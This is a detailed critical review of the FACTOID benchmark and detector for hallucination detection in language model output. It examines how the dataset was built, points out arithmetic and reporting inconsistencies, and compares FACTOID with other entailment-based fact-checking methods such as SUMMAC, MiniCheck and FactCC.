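# The FACTOID benchmark for factual entailment and hallucination detection

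## What textual entailment checks, and why the authors find it insufficient

FACTOID is a dataset and a method for detecting false statements, called hallucinations, in the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The paper starts from textual entailment, an older task in which a program decides whether one text supports another, and argues that it misses too many hallucinations. It proposes "factual entailment", which also marks the words that conflict and names the type of error. The dataset holds about two million sentence pairs for training and testing such a detector, and the paper uses the detector to rank 15 language models.

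Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues described the benchmark in a March 2024 preprint, *FACtual enTailment fOr hallucInation Detection*, and revised it as *FACTOID* for the May 2025 TrustNLP workshop on trustworthy language processing. The preprint has seven authors. All of them except Krishnav Rajbangshi are also named on the revision. Vipula Rawte, the corresponding author, worked with Amit Sheth and Amitava Das at the University of South Carolina's AI Institute, and the other authors come from institutions in Bangladesh, India and the United States.

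Sheth has argued elsewhere that trustworthy AI needs both statistical methods, which learn patterns from data, and symbolic methods, which work on explicit knowledge such as rules (Gaur and Sheth, 2024, *Building Trustworthy NeuroSymbolic AI Systems*). The FACTOID detector is purely neural. For instance, it has no explicit table of presidents and their terms of office, which FACTOID's main example calls for.

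### Evidence and the three verdicts

The group's earlier paper, Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, defines hallucination as content "that deviates from the real facts". That is hard to automate, because a program has no direct access to the real facts. It has other texts. So a checker usually retrieves documents from a search engine or an archive and compares the generated text with them. (Retrieval can also come earlier: in retrieval-augmented generation, the language model receives the documents before it writes.)

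This substitution changes the question. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) separates factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with a given source. For example, a summary that adds a correct date missing from the article is factual but unfaithful, while one that copies a mistake from the article is faithful but not factual.

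Textual entailment, also called natural language inference, is a way to test faithfulness. A program receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. For example, the premise "The mayor resigned on Tuesday" supports "The mayor has resigned" and contradicts "The mayor has never resigned". It leaves open "The mayor resigned over a scandal", so the right verdict for that pair is neutral, or "not enough information". A typical model outputs a probability for each verdict. Two standard training sets are SNLI, whose sentences derive from image captions, and the broader MNLI.

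### The authors' objections

One objection, which appears only in the 2024 version, is that the generated text and the reference text may contain the same invention. Each then supports the other, so the verdict is useless as evidence of truth. Rawte and colleagues are right about this, but the argument applies equally to factual entailment. Their detector also takes a generated text and a retrieved document, and relies on the document being correct. If the document is wrong and the language model repeats its error, the two agree, and the detector marks no span because it outputs spans only for contradictions. A better reference text, or several independent ones, would help.

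Both versions also point out that missing support does not prove hallucination, since the document may contain too little information or discuss a different side of the topic. This is true too, but the neutral verdict already covers these cases. The objection applies to checkers that merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single class of unsupported claims. It does not distinguish factual entailment from ordinary three-way entailment, because factual entailment keeps the same three verdicts.

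The complaint that entailment doesn't locate the error is stronger. An entailment verdict applies to a whole pair of texts, so an editor who compares a long paragraph with a long document and gets "contradiction" still has to find the error. Factual entailment returns the conflicting words from both texts and one of four error types: a wrong number, a mix-up of periods, a wrong place or an invented person. How much this helps depends on the alternative, since a checker that works sentence by sentence already narrows the search to one sentence.

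The authors also argue from results on their own data, where conventional entailment averages 0.32 and their detector averages 0.665. Their fourth conceptual objection, new in 2025, concerns methods that split a claim into small facts.

### President Obama and the troops

In the example, which comes from the 2023 paper, a user asks for the American stance on the Russia-Ukraine war, and the language model writes that U.S. President Barack Obama has declared that the country will not deploy troops. In the retrieved document, a White House release from April 2022, Joe Biden says American troops will not fight Russian troops and promises military assistance. Factual entailment gives contradiction a score of 0.99, pairs "Barack Obama" with "Joe Biden", and gives a score of 0.74 to "temporal issue", the category for text that mixes events from different periods.

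The paper is unclear about what the conventional model gets wrong here. The opening diagram of the 2025 version shows two sets of scores, one with 0.99 for contradiction and the other with 0.99 for neutral. A later diagram attributes the contradiction scores to the authors' own detector, so the neutral scores presumably belong to the conventional model. The caption fits that reading, since it says conventional entailment struggles to identify the case as a refutation. But in the body text of both versions, textual entailment labels the pair "supportive".

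Both labels would be wrong, but "support" would pass the sentence as accurate, while "neutral" would send it to a human reviewer in any system that flags unsupported sentences.

Neutral is also a defensible answer. In the diagram, one text reports a statement by Obama and the other a statement by Biden, and two politicians can say the same thing. The conflict lies in the words "U.S. President", and only a reader who knows who held the office at the time would notice it. The printed extract gives Biden no title, and the generated sentence gives no date, so it could be about 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and Obama was in office. An entailment model that answers "contradiction" here is using knowledge from outside the premise. That may be desirable in a hallucination detector, but it is a different task from the one SNLI and MNLI define, and a model that fails at it has not quite failed at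 entailment. A retriever could also fix this case by passing along more of the White House page, which identifies Biden as president.

The group had already built an entailment checker. In 2023, Rawte and colleagues proposed FACTUALITY_GB, which sends the original prompt to Google, collects the top 20 results, and picks the 20 sentences in them most similar to the prompt. RoBERTa Large, trained on SNLI to judge entailment, then compares each generated sentence with each of those 20. Generated sentences that score high on "refute" or "not enough information" go to a human. The method flagged 26% of sentences.

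That figure measures workload, not accuracy. It matches the share of hallucinated sentences (about 129,000 of 492,000) in HILT, the group's hand-annotated dataset, but the checker and the annotators may have picked different sentences.

The 2023 paper lists a limitation that is more awkward for the later FACTOID papers. It says its plain entailment model can distinguish sentences that contain different entities, "such as *Barack Obama* and *Joe Biden*", but cannot separate similar ones like "AI" and "AAAI". The FACTOID papers use the same pair of names, Obama and Biden, to show that plain entailment is inadequate. Both positions can be true, because telling two names apart is a weaker feat than returning "contradiction", but the example looks much less decisive after reading the earlier paper.

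### Entailment with a better setup

Other researchers had also got poor results with entailment models, and some traced the problem to the setup. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) studied how to detect summaries that disagree with the article they summarise. Earlier attempts had done badly, and one had reached 52% accuracy on a two-way decision, barely above guessing.

They attributed the problem to text length, because entailment models train on pairs of single sentences and researchers were giving them whole articles. In one example they give, a model that reads a full document and a three-sentence summary assigns a 0.91 probability of entailment, although nothing in the document supports the third sentence. When the model compares the texts sentence by sentence, the best-matching document sentences support the first two summary sentences with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99,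 and the third with 0.04.

The simplest version of their method turns this into a score. Let $E_{ij}$ be the probability that document sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$, and let the summary have $N$ sentences. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i E_{ij}$$

In the example, this is the mean of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which is 0.67. Each maximum reflects the best available evidence for its sentence, and the low third value shows that the problem is in the third sentence.

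Across six datasets, an MNLI-trained model scored 56.4% balanced accuracy when given whole documents and whole summaries. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on good summaries and the accuracy on bad ones, so guessing gives 50%.) The same model reached 71.2%, without retraining or a new architecture, when Laban and colleagues split each document into two-sentence blocks and each summary into single sentences.

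Smaller units are only part of the explanation. When the researchers used a model trained on both MNLI and VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset, the same change raised the score only from 72.1% to 72.5%. Better training data had already provided most of the benefit. SNLI gave the worst results of the training sets they tried, which they attributed to its origin in image captions. This matters for FACTOID because the group behind it used SNLI in 2023 and names it as one of two training sets when describing the limits of conventional entailment. Some of the limits the group attributes to entailment as a task may come from using a model trained on captions.

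Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, took the training-data approach further. To train a small model to check every fact in a sentence against evidence scattered over several sentences, they had GPT-4 write the training examples. In one of their two procedures, GPT-3.5 breaks a claim into its component facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, and then writes a document that contains all of these sentences and so supports the claim. If GPT-4 writes the document again with one of the sentences left out, the new version usually no longer supports the claim. The small model is thus trained on nearly identical documents with opposite labels and has to learn which detail makes the difference.

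The best model has 770 million parameters and was trained on about 14,000 such synthetic examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. It matched GPT-4 on a collection of ten human-annotated datasets at one four-hundredth of the cost. It gives only two verdicts, supported or unsupported, because contradictions were rare in those datasets. It also marks no spans, so FACTOID's point about location still holds. But its results weaken the broader claim that entailment methods cannot find factual errors in language model output.

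### Splitting a claim into parts

In the 2025 version, Rawte and colleagues add an objection to a popular rival approach, which breaks generated text into "atomic facts" and checks each one separately. They argue that splitting the text loses the relations between the facts, so every fact may pass even though the text as a whole is false. Neither of their two examples illustrates this well.

In the first, they have a language model split the Obama sentence into a subject ("US President Barack Obama"), an action ("declared") and a statement (that the US will refrain from deploying troops). The authors conclude that nobody can verify from these parts whether the president is Obama or Biden. But the parts are grammatical units, and one like "declared" can't be checked because it is neither true nor false. A sensible split would produce "Barack Obama is the U.S. president" as a separate claim,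 where a checker could find the error.

The second sentence claims that the Obama administration shut down the Amber Alert program, which issues alerts about missing children, because of the government shutdown of October 2013. The authors write that, after the split, it is unclear which shutdown caused the other. Yet one of their three parts still gives the causal direction, since it says in substance that the program was shut down because of the government shutdown.

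The worry may still be right even though the two examples are poor, and later work allows a better test. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) instructs a language model to check a claim in three steps. First, the model splits the claim into sub-claims. Each must follow from the original claim and be something a source could confirm or refute, and together they must mean the same as the original. Next, the model searches the source for evidence on each sub-claim and labels the sub-claim entailed, contradicted or neutral. Finally, it counts the whole claim as supported only if every sub-claim is entailed.

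These instructions raised the accuracy of four reasoning models (models trained to work through intermediate steps before answering) by an average of 3.76 percentage points on three datasets of model-written claims, answers and summaries. Four ordinary language models gained about half as much, and all four got worse on the summaries.

Adding the steps one at a time, on 100 examples per dataset, gives a more informative result. Averaged over the three datasets, accuracy is 74.1% with no instructions. Splitting alone lowers it to 73.3%. Separating "neutral" from "contradicted" then raises it to 75.0%, and requiring evidence for each part raises it to 76.4%. On these numbers, Rawte and colleagues are right that splitting a claim is not enough on its own. It helps when the checker must also find evidence for each part and keep the three verdicts apart.

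Eliav and colleagues also measured the loss that FACTOID warns about. They checked by hand whether the sub-claims for a sample of 40 claims covered everything in the original. With the three-step instructions, the sub-claims did so for 92% of claims with one reasoning model and 95% with another. This suggests a real but modest loss, affecting perhaps one claim in fifteen, though the sample is small.

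HallDetect, which Oukelmoun and colleagues published in August 2026, hands the verdicts to a small entailment model. A language model extracts the claims from a response and must copy their wording, so that it doesn't quietly correct them. The program then cuts the source document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives at most 31 overlapping pieces $k$ of different lengths. The entailment model compares each claim $c$ with every piece:

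$$\text{Score}(c) = \max_k P(\text{entailment}\mid k,c) - \max_k P(\text{contradiction}\mid k,c)$$

The strongest support and the strongest contradiction can come from different parts of the document. If any claim scores zero or below, the system flags the whole response. The output links each claim to the evidence for or against it, so this method, like factual entailment, locates errors, but it marks whole claims instead of words.

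On a dataset of news summaries, HallDetect reached an F1 score between 0.734 and 0.771, depending on the language model that extracted the claims. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of hallucinations caught. The same entailment model scored 0.638 when it read the whole document at once. HallDetect scored higher because it caught far more hallucinations (recall rose from 0.517 to at least 0.961), although more of its flags were false alarms (precision fell from 0.833 to between 0.580 and 0.643). On three of four benchmarks, it beat the other methods tested, but on dialogue summaries its best F1 was only 0.362.

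HallDetect splits the response and cuts up the source, while the whole-document baseline does neither, so the experiment can't show which change helped. The comparison also leaves out MiniCheck, the closest competitor, which keeps sentences whole and whose developers found splitting unnecessary. HallDetect's developers report that when a "he" or "it" is separated from the noun it refers to, the checker can find a contradiction that isn't there. Here the relation between two parts of a text really is lost, which supports FACTOID's objection better than either of its own examples does.

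## How the FACTOID sentence pairs were made

Rawte and colleagues built the FACTOID sentence pairs from HILT, a dataset of 75,000 short passages from their 2023 paper. Fifteen language models each wrote 5,000 passages, half in response to New York Times tweets, which served as factually correct prompts, and half in response to headlines from the fact-checking site Politifact, which served as false ones. In one example, the false prompt was that Kamala Harris and Elon Musk were getting married, and the model described a California wedding with 50 guests and a saxophone performance by Harris's ex-husband.

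Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled the passages sentence by sentence. The group had first annotated 2,000 samples itself and hired only workers who scored over 90% against those labels. Each hallucinated sentence received one of six categories: a wrong number ("numeric nuisance"), a wrongly expanded acronym ("acronym ambiguity"), an invented person ("generated golem"), an unsupported quotation ("virtual voice"), a wrong place ("geographic erratum") or a mix-up of time periods ("time wrap").

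Agreement on these categories was good, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.78 for the tweets and 0.88 for the Politifact headlines (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). But according to a footnote, these scores come from three graduate students, so they are weak evidence about the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers could also choose only one category per sentence. One generated sentence, for instance, is wrong about both the event that the Eiffel Tower commemorates and the year construction began, but it gets only one label.

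### Which sentences FACTOID takes

Both versions of the FACTOID paper give the number of hallucinated sentences in HILT as 129,000 and state a plan to expand "these 129K sentences". The figure comes from an addition error. HILT's statistics have four columns, two for correct prompts and two for false ones, and the printed column totals add up to 129,636. But the entries in one of the false-prompt columns sum to 16,584, and the printed total is exactly twice that, 33,168. With the correct sum, HILT has 113,052 hallucinated sentences.

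FACTOID uses only 41,725 of them. It leaves out all responses to false prompts and two of the six categories, and it renames the other four "bothersome numbers", "imaginary figure", "place" and "temporal issue". FACTOID describes what it discarded as "a few rare categories". Acronym errors are fairly rare, with 4,310 sentences, but unsupported quotations are the most common category in HILT, with 42,544. There may still be a good reason to drop the quotations, since a made-up quotation has no obvious word to replace.

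About 37% of the remaining sentences come from HILT's "intrinsic" column, which covers responses that are correct but add something extra. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France adds that Paris is also the world fashion capital. This addition is more a digression than a falsehood, so some of FACTOID's "hallucinated" sentences may be true.

### Replacing a detail

HILT labels single sentences and does not pair them with contradicting ones, so Rawte and colleagues created the second sentence of each pair. They took a hallucinated sentence, replaced one detail and had a language model rephrase the result. The original and rewritten sentences form a negative pair. The program records which words it replaced, so the span labels require no extra work. The error type carries over from HILT.

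For numbers, a pattern-matching program finds each figure and changes it at random by up to 20%. The printed example doesn't follow this rule. In the original sentence, Twitter cuts 8% of its workforce, so the new figure should be between 6.4% and 9.6%, but the figures in the three rewritten sentences are 10%, 4% and 2%. These would fit a limit of 20 percentage points, but such a limit makes no sense for ages or prices.

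To replace a person's name, the program looks it up in word2vec, a model that represents words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts lie close together, and picks other names within a set distance. "Hasan Cetin", a rescuer in an earthquake story, becomes "Kader Hairat", "Safiq Masin" or "Shifaq Zaman". According to HILT, there is no evidence that Cetin exists, and neither version of the FACTOID paper mentions a check on the replacements. The sentences also need not conflict. In one, Cetin says that the thought of the survivors motivated him, and in another, Masin says much the same. Two rescuers could both truthfully say this, so the pair counts as a contradiction only if the reader assumes that both sentences are about the same man.

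For places, the program instead looks for names that are far apart, so a medical plane that crashed in Nevada crashes in Tokyo, Oslo or Melbourne. (The pseudocode in both versions selects the five most similar entities and makes no exception for places.) Real errors are often subtler. In FACTOID's own example of a hallucinated location, the model puts an earthquake near Elazig when it struck in Hatay, which is also in Turkey. A detector trained on swaps like Nevada for Tokyo has therefore had an easier task than the one it will face in use.

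Mix-ups of periods needed human help. In the 2024 version, Rawte and colleagues go through the steps for the sentence about Obama and the Amber Alert program:

1. A person writes a question about the sentence, here when the program started, and the language model Llama answers 1996.
2. The program subtracts a random number between 50 and 150 to get a new year.
3. Llama names the U.S. president in that year, and the program puts that name in place of "Obama".

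The example gives the year 1806 and Thomas Jefferson, but subtracting at most 150 from 1996 can't give a year before 1846. The 2025 version drops the range and replaces two of the three Jeffersons with Bush and Trump. Subtracting from 1996 can't give a year when Trump was president, so this example didn't come from the recipe either. Two students handled the whole category in two weeks. The table lists 6,600 sentences and the text says 7,500. Even at the lower count, each student averaged about 235 sentences a day, including weekends.

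### The Twitter layoffs

The number example is worth following to the end, because HILT also gives the true figure. The prompt was a tweet about further layoffs at Twitter. The model wrote that they came after Twitter had announced a cut of 8% of its global workforce, "or roughly 600 people". HILT's correction is that Twitter laid off 200 people, roughly 10%. News coverage agrees: according to Gulf Today's *Twitter lays off 10 per cent of current workforce* (2023), the company cut at least 200 employees, or about 10%. (The headcount of 2,300 that Elon Musk had given a month earlier would make it nearer 9%.)

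FACTOID shortens the model's sentence, dropping the figure of 600 people, and pairs it with the rewritten sentences containing 10%, 4% and 2%. All three pairs are negative. But HILT gives 10% as the fact, so in that pair the hallucinated original has the wrong number and the "contradicting" sentence has the right one. In the other two pairs, both numbers are wrong. The rest of the sentence is doubtful in every version, because Gulf Today attributes the news to people familiar with the matter and mentions no announcement that month.

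A negative label in FACTOID means that two sentences conflict. It doesn't indicate which of them is false, or whether both are. This is normal for entailment data, but it weakens the claim that factual entailment is a new, more factual kind of entailment, because the labels don't depend on the facts.

It also means HILT's human annotation contributes less than one might expect. A true sentence about the layoffs would have been just as good a starting point, since the replacement creates the contradiction. The annotators mainly supply the error type, which a program could usually infer from the kind of word it replaced. It couldn't infer errors of period this way, because swapping Obama for Jefferson and swapping one rescuer for another both replace one person with another.

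### Paraphrasing

The authors aim for up to five paraphrases of each sentence. They keep a paraphrase if it differs from the sentence by more than two words and RoBERTa Large, trained on SNLI, classifies it as following from the sentence. The group's 2023 checker used the same model and training set. If the FACTOID papers are right that such a model misses wrong names and numbers, it will also miss a paraphrase that changes one by accident, and a pair labelled as agreeing may then contain a contradiction. Some of the printed paraphrases are loose in other ways. One drops the rescuer's statement about his motives and says instead that he "tirelessly worked to ensure the safety and comfort" of the survivors.

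To choose a paraphraser, the group compared three models on how many usable paraphrases they produced, how many of these were correct, and how varied the wording was. In the 2024 version, the models are Pegasus, T5 and GPT-3. In the 2025 version, Rawte and colleagues list Llama 3, Pegasus and GPT-4, but all nine numbers are the same. GPT-4 has GPT-3's scores, Llama 3 has Pegasus's, and Pegasus has T5's, which lowers Pegasus's correctness from 94.38% to 83.84% without explanation. At least one of the tables must be wrong, and the simplest explanation is that the names changed without a new experiment.

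### Counting the pairs

FACTOID's statistics list 1,938,227 positive pairs and 230,440 negative ones. These are the negative pairs by category:

| Category | Sentences from HILT | New negative pairs | New pairs per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary figure | 14,800 | 62,160 | 4.2 |
| Place | 13,050 | 56,115 | 4.3 |
| Bothersome numbers | 7,275 | 40,740 | 5.6 |
| Temporal issue | 6,600 | 29,700 | 4.5 |
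| All | 41,725 | 188,715 | 4.5 |

The total of 230,440 includes the 41,725 HILT sentences themselves, and the positive total includes 364,000 sentences counted as correct in HILT. Neither version explains what these sentences are paired with. Without them, FACTOID has about 1.76 million pairs.

The pseudocode would produce 25 new pairs per sentence, from five replacement entities with five paraphrases each, but the reported average is 4.5. Filtering probably doesn't explain the difference. If 88% of the paraphrases pass the entailment filter, as the paraphraser's correctness score suggests, and a human reviewer rejects a fifth of those, 17 or 18 of the 25 remain. A limit of five paraphrases per sentence doesn't explain it either, because the number category averages 5.6 new pairs per sentence.

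The ratios in the last column are exact: 14,800 times 4.2 is 62,160, and 7,275 times 5.6 is 40,740. The same holds for the positive pairs, where the multipliers are 4.2, 4.4, 4.1 and 4.7. Eight real counts would almost never produce such exact ratios. Presumably the authors multiplied the number of source sentences by an average number of paraphrases. If so, the total of two million pairs is an estimate.

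The authors write that they also expanded the correct sentences to avoid class imbalance, where one label far outnumbers the other. By their own figures, this made the imbalance worse. Expanding only the hallucinated sentences would have given FACTOID 364,000 positive and 230,440 negative pairs, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. Expanding both made the ratio 8.4 to 1, so a program that answered "support" for every pair would be right 89% of the time. The statistics also list no neutral pairs, although factual entailment has a neutral verdict.

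### Human checks

Only the 2025 version describes a human review of the finished pairs. An independent annotator judged whether the two sentences in a pair contradicted each other, and the group discarded 20% of the pairs as unacceptable. The review seems to have concerned the negative pairs, because one of the two examples of a bad pair is "Mark ate an apple" with "An apple was eaten by Mark", a paraphrase that would be acceptable as a positive pair.

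One annotator is unlikely to have read every pair. At five seconds each, the new negative pairs alone would take about 260 hours, and the whole dataset nearly ten times as long. If the annotator read only a sample, roughly a fifth of the unread pairs are probably bad too and remain in the dataset. If the annotator read everything, the pair counts should have dropped between the two versions, but they are identical. The 2024 counts could already exclude the discarded pairs, but a pair-by-pair review would be very unlikely to leave eight exact multiples.

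The group also used Mechanical Turk to sort pairs into good and bad, and two annotators reached a kappa of 0.8 on 1,000 samples. If each rejected 20% of the pairs, they would have agreed on about 94% of them. People can evidently recognise a bad pair, but the agreement score doesn't show how many bad pairs remain.

### The public release

Outsiders can't settle these questions because very little of the data is public. In the 2024 version, Rawte and colleagues describe the dataset and an online demo as publicly available, with links to Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. In April 2025, the dataset there had 531 rows, about one for every 4,000 pairs in the paper, and had last been updated in February 2024, a month before the preprint. The 2025 version more accurately describes the release as "a sample". The demo was still running in June 2024 but showed an error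 message by April 2025.

The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone reuse the rows. Both versions end with a promise to share all resources openly, but no larger release seems to have followed. The 531 rows are enough for another group to see examples of the labels, but not to recount the pairs or train the detector on the same data.

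## Training the detector and reading its scores

The FACTOID detector gives three outputs for each pair of texts: a verdict, the conflicting words and an error type. Rawte and colleagues train it by multi-task learning, which means that a single network learns all three tasks at once and shares some of its parts between them. The standard way to do this is to minimise a weighted sum of the errors:

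$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{verdict}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{span}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{type}}$$

Each term is a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the correct labels, and the weights $\lambda$ determine how much each task counts. Learning one task can help with another. For example, a network that has learned to pick out "Barack Obama" in one text and "Joe Biden" in the other is already close to detecting the contradiction. But training on one task can also change the shared parts of the network in ways that make it worse at another. Neither version of the paper gives the weights or compares the detector with one trained on the verdict alone, which would help show whether the other tasks improve the verdict.

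### One pair through the network

In the 2025 version, the Obama sentence and the White House extract go to Jina, an embedding model. It converts a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, processes these embeddings. The diagram also has two blocks of RoFormer, apparently one for each text. RoFormer encodes the position of a word by rotating the word's vector, and the angle grows with the position. When the network compares a word at position $m$, with vector $q$, to a word at position $n$, with vector $k$, the two rotations partly cancel:

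$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\,k$$

Only the distance $n-m$ remains, so "Obama" relates to "declared" in the same way whether the two words open a document or close it.

SpanBERT handles the conflicting words. Its developers trained it to fill in runs of consecutive missing words, which makes it good at treating a name like "Barack Obama" as a unit.

For this pair, the three outputs are "refute", "Barack Obama :: Joe Biden" and "temporal issue". "Temporal issue" scores 0.74, compared with 0.11 for imaginary figure, 0.09 for place and 0.06 for bothersome numbers. The type scores add up to 1 and there is no "other" option, so a different kind of error, such as a made-up quotation, still gets one of these four labels.

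The one exception to the paired spans is when the error is an imaginary figure and the retrieved document names nobody else. The detector then marks words only in the generated text. This probably happens often in practice, since documents rarely mention people who don't exist. But the training pairs include no such cases, because the program that made them always put in another name.

The 2024 version uses e5-mistral-7b-instruct instead of Jina and GPT-3 instead of Llama 3. Both versions use SpanBERT and RoFormer. Rawte and colleagues say they chose both embedding models, e5-mistral-7b-instruct and Jina, for their top classification performance on MTEB, a public leaderboard.

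Both versions of the FACTOID paper illustrate the benefit of long-text embeddings with a paragraph about a sunset and five paraphrases of it. The similarity between the original and one paraphrase is 0.76 with MiniLM, a smaller embedding model, and 0.93 with Jina, which the 2024 detector doesn't use. But all six texts agree, so the example shows only that Jina rates paraphrases as similar. A detector also has to register a difference when one paragraph has the sun setting in the east, and neither version tests such a case. The FACTOID pairs printed in the paper are single sentences, so an input limit of thousands of words makes no difference for them.

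### Dice loss and unbalanced data

Cross-entropy, the most common loss for classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label, so a confident wrong answer produces a large loss. Rawte and colleagues use it for spans and error types. They use dice loss for the verdict because FACTOID has over eight positive pairs for every negative one.

On data like this, cross-entropy mostly rewards overall accuracy, and easy examples of the common class overwhelm the rare one in training, according to *Dice Loss for Data-imbalanced NLP Tasks* (2019). Dice loss measures overlap instead. A paper on finding tumours in brain scans, *MRI brain tumor segmentation and uncertainty estimation using 3D-UNet architectures* (2020), gives it as

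$$L_{\text{dice}} = 1 - \frac{2\sum_i p_i g_i}{\sum_i p_i^2 + \sum_i g_i^2 + \epsilon}$$

For FACTOID, $p_i$ would be the network's predicted probability that pair $i$ belongs to a given class, and $g_i$ is 1 if the pair belongs to that class and 0 if not. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Suppose 11 of 100 pairs are contradictions and a network answers "support" every time. If the class in the formula is "refute", every $p_i$ is 0 and the loss is 1, the worst possible value, even though the network is right about the other 89 pairs. If the class is "support", the same network has a loss of only 0.06.

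So the formula helps only if it targets the rare class or if the classes have different weights. The 2024 version cites *Generalised Dice overlap as a deep learning loss function* (Sudre, Li and colleagues, 2017), whose loss gives small classes more weight. With weights inversely proportional to class size, the network that always predicts support gets a loss of 0.36. Rawte and colleagues don't say which form they used.

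Sudre and colleagues designed their loss for medical images, where a program labels every pixel and very few belong to the lesion. The closest equivalent in FACTOID is span detection, since only 2 of the 15 words in the Obama sentence belong to the span. FACTOID uses cross-entropy for this task but doesn't explain why. Cross-entropy may work fine here, especially if the detector predicts just the first and last word of a span.

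### The results

| Error type | Traditional entailment | Factual entailment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary figure | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Place | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Bothersome numbers | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Temporal issue | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.665 | 0.345 |

The detector beats the baseline by an average of 34.5 percentage points, roughly doubling its score. Most of the gain comes from numbers and time, where the baseline is very weak.

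The percentages elsewhere in the paper don't match. The stated improvement in accuracy is 40% in both abstracts, 30% in the 2024 list of contributions, and 40% again in the 2025 list. As a relative increase, the gain is 108%. Weighting the categories by their number of negative pairs gives 31.5 points, which is close to 30 but not to 40. The caption of the 2024 results chart mentions six categories, so one of the figures could come from an earlier experiment with all of HILT's error types. The table has 59% for performance on temporal issues, but the limitations section of both versions has 66%, which was probably copied from the overall average.

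All ten numbers from the authors' table are identical in the two versions. The baseline scores would be expected to stay the same, but the detector had a new embedding model and a new language model, and retraining would be unlikely to reproduce four scores to the second decimal. The 2025 table therefore most likely shows the 2024 detector's results, and there may be no results for the detector with Jina and Llama 3.

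### What the scores could mean

The authors call the scores accuracy, but the scores don't make sense as the share of all answers that are correct, which is what accuracy normally means. Under that definition, a program that always answered "support" would score 0.894 and easily beat the detector, and the baseline's 0.12 on temporal issues would be far worse than random guessing.

The scores make more sense if they are the share of contradictions that each model catches. In that case, the baseline misses 88% of the temporal errors and the detector misses 41%. But the scores then don't measure false alarms, so a program that always answered "refute" would score a perfect 1.0. False alarms matter because positive pairs are so common. If the detector wrongly refuted 10% of them, it would raise about 194,000 false alarms across the dataset, compared with 156,000 correct refutations.

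Neither version names the baseline model, although SNLI and MNLI are mentioned as typical training sets. The choice matters, because Laban and colleagues moved a single entailment model's score by nearly 15 points by changing how they split the text. The group used RoBERTa Large trained on SNLI in its 2023 checker and also to filter FACTOID's paraphrases. For temporal errors, the 2024 version describes swapping the president's name in existing paraphrases. If this model is also the baseline, it would be tested on pairs that it had labelled "support" before the swap, which may be why the baseline does so badly on them.

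The paper also doesn't describe how training pairs were separated from test pairs. One hallucinated sentence produces four or five nearly identical negative pairs. A random split could put the Twitter sentence with 10% in the training set and the one with 2% in the test set, so the detector could do well by memorising the sentence. To prevent this, all pairs from the same sentence must be on the same side of the split, and preferably all pairs about the same news story should be too.

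I expect a few lines of code that compare the figures in both sentences would do well on the number category, where the detector scores 0.67. Every negative pair there conflicts because a program changed a figure, so this code should catch nearly all of them. It would be useless on real documents, where two texts can contain different figures without contradicting each other, which suggests that FACTOID's pairs are a poor substitute for real documents.

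The authors report no score for span detection, the most useful part of factual entailment, although they had the labels needed to calculate one.

### An older detector with a clearer test

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues built a similar detector more than four years before FACTOID and tested it on real errors (*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, 2019). Neither version of the FACTOID paper cites their work.

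"Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization" trains its detector on sentences from news articles that a program altered. To make inconsistent examples, the program swapped names and numbers for others from the same article, changed pronouns, and added or removed "not". To make consistent ones, it rephrased sentences by translating them into another language and back. This produced about a million examples, half of them inconsistent with the article. The swaps are harder to catch than FACTOID's, where Nevada becomes Tokyo, because the wrong name also appears in the article.

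The researchers trained BERT on these examples and called the detector FactCC. A second version, FactCCX, also predicts the incorrect words in the summary and the relevant words in the article, so it produces two of the three outputs of factual entailment. For the test, they hand-labelled 503 sentences from real summarisation systems. FactCC reached 74.15% class-balanced accuracy and FactCCX 72.88%. BERT reached only 51.51% after training on MNLI and 52.07% after training on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

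These numbers are much easier to interpret than FACTOID's because any constant answer would score 50% and the baselines are named. The baselines use the same network as FactCC, so the gap of about 22 points must come from the training data. Part of the gap may be due to text length, since the MNLI model was trained on sentence pairs and then given whole articles. Multi-task learning didn't improve classification here, as adding span prediction slightly lowered accuracy.

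Kryściński and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to mark the relevant words in 100 examples without seeing the detector's choices. About 66% of FactCCX's spans in the summaries lay entirely within the spans the workers marked. In another experiment, workers who saw FactCCX's highlights finished 21% faster, and agreement between workers rose from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.25. Agreement was still poor, but the experiment is direct evidence for FACTOID's best argument, that locating an error helps the person checking it.

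Most of FactCC's errors involved common-sense mistakes in the summaries. People spot these mistakes easily, but they are hard to produce by swapping words, so FACTOID's method would miss them too.

### Span detection on real errors

Newer datasets use mistakes that language models actually make. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called PsiloQA. GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, and 24 language models then answered the questions without seeing the passages, which led to many wrong answers. GPT-4o marked the incorrect words. The dataset has about 64,000 training examples in 14 languages, and labelling it cost an estimated $535.

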